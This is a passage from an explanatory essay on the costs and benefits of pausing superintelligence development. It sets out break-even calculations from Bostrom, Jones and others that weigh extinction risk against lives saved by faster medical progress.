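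Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, researchers would spend most of a ten-year pause that began in 2026 on less useful research. Amodei, by contrast, thinks researchers can already learn a great deal about safety from today's models.

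Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Jones on money and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer each year and carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have a lot. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. But many economists think that the value of money falls faster than that. In Jones's middle case, the well-being a person gets from a year of life is

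well-being = 7 − 1 ÷ *c*

where *c* is income compared with today's American average. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people get. In this case, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it shouldn't run the AI at all in either case.

In a second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, at the start. With the same middle-case values, a risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking for 10% growth, and a risk of up to 7.1% for instant, infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and Jones points out that they are measured in the same units as extinction risk. The case against waiting therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

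Jones compares using AI with not using it, so his limits don't show how long to wait. He notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and according to a 2025 correction, some pause is best under certain assumptions.

Society could also pay for more safety research without delaying superintelligence. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a newer paper of his on how much to spend. His earlier paper values an American life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to each person. If spending on that scale could make superintelligence safe quickly, a long delay would be much harder to defend, but some safety research may take time however much is spent.

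### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that each year's delay in developing advanced technology loses a vast number of happy lives that a civilisation spread across space could have supported. Even so, he concluded that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should care about safety rather than speed.

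The argument for delay depends on how long the future could be. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take away one part in 100 million of that time. One percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected future by one part in 100. On this view, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

That calculation assumes that nothing else destroys civilisation during the delay. Suppose nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, so it has to reduce the risk from AI by about as much to compensate. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger from AI against these other dangers and was surprised at how easily it could be rational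 for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

Caring about the distant future usually means taking fewer risks, but Jones found an exception. In his model, if AI halves the death rate and society values the future almost as much as the present, it is worth accepting an existential risk of more than 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. This is an argument against giving up superintelligence for good, but it has little bearing on a ten-year delay, after which nearly all future generations would still live longer.

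In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out future generations. He also thinks it misrepresents people now alive. If people were asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

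Responding to similar criticism in the discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complicated position. He also notes that people care about their parents as well as their children, and thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Nobody has measured how much risk people would accept on these terms, and a careful international survey would be a start.

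### Age, discounting and trials

The break-even point varies widely between people. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old has a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years and an 80-year-old has a 60% chance. With the other numbers unchanged, the delay has to cut the risk by only half a percentage point to benefit the younger person, but by 28.5 points to benefit the older one. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to have more reason to want an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would favour a shorter wait.

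The model also counts lives rather than years of life. Most people who die during a delay will be old. If a cure gave them another 10 years on average, and a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would fall from 3.6 points to about 0.9. If superintelligence could reverse ageing, old people would gain as much as young ones and the break-even point would stay at 3.6. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about whether superintelligence would cure diseases one at a time or stop ageing.

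Some people value benefits less the later they come. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's 8.1-month wait lengthens to 2.6 years, because the danger is much nearer than the centuries of extra life. But if life after superintelligence is much better than life now, people who discount the future will want it to start sooner.

Medicines developed by superintelligence would still have to go through trials and manufacturing. Bostrom's timing model leaves this out by assuming that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds. If cures take eight years to reach patients in either case, a ten-year delay still moves their arrival from year 8 to year 18, and preventable deaths continue for ten more years. But if governments used the delay to reform trials and cut the eight years to four, the cures would arrive in year 14, so the delay would postpone them by six years instead of ten.

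### If the delay fails

A delay only helps if it lowers the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could raise it. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips and training methods might keep improving, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap once the pause ended. A pause might also become a permanent ban, and nobody would get the benefits. In the discussion of his paper, a critic called most of the section on these risks straw men. For example, Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones. The critic accepted that this could have happened in 2023 but thought it unlikely in 2026.

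The break-even model can include the chance that the pause fails. Suppose the risk now is 15%, and ten years of waiting would cut it to 5% if the pause worked but raise it to 20% if it didn't. With *s* at 50%, the delay benefits people now alive only if the pause has at least a 55% chance of working, and nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

Another assumption in the model is that a catastrophe kills everyone and does nothing worse. Bostrom points out that some people might survive an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would make an early launch less dangerous. Some of his critics fear that a few powerful people would use superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. For anyone who considers that worse than death, a delay that made it less likely would be worth more than it is in the model.

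### Could a pause speed up medicine at first?

Some supporters of a ban on self-improvement work think a delay might do more good than harm for the first few years, because companies would redirect resources to fields such as medicine. A model's abilities depend heavily on the data and exercises its developers choose, so a company that trains a model to improve AI leaves it less useful for biology than it could have been. Without a ban, companies racing to improve their own models might also outbid hospitals and universities for chips. Supporters accept that medicine would eventually be less advanced than it would have been with faster general progress in AI.

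The argument depends on investors continuing to pay once the largest potential payoff is gone, which they may not do. It also depends on computing power being what medicine lacks. New drugs would still have to go through trials, so few of the extra ones would reach patients in the first five years. For the same reason, Bostrom doubts that even systems close to superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly.

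If redirected research nevertheless prevented 2% of deaths in each year of a ten-year delay, it would save about 1.2 million lives a year, a huge achievement for any medical programme. In the break-even model, this would lower *s* from 50% to 48%, and the delay would need to reduce risk by 3.4 percentage points, rather than 3.6, to be justified.
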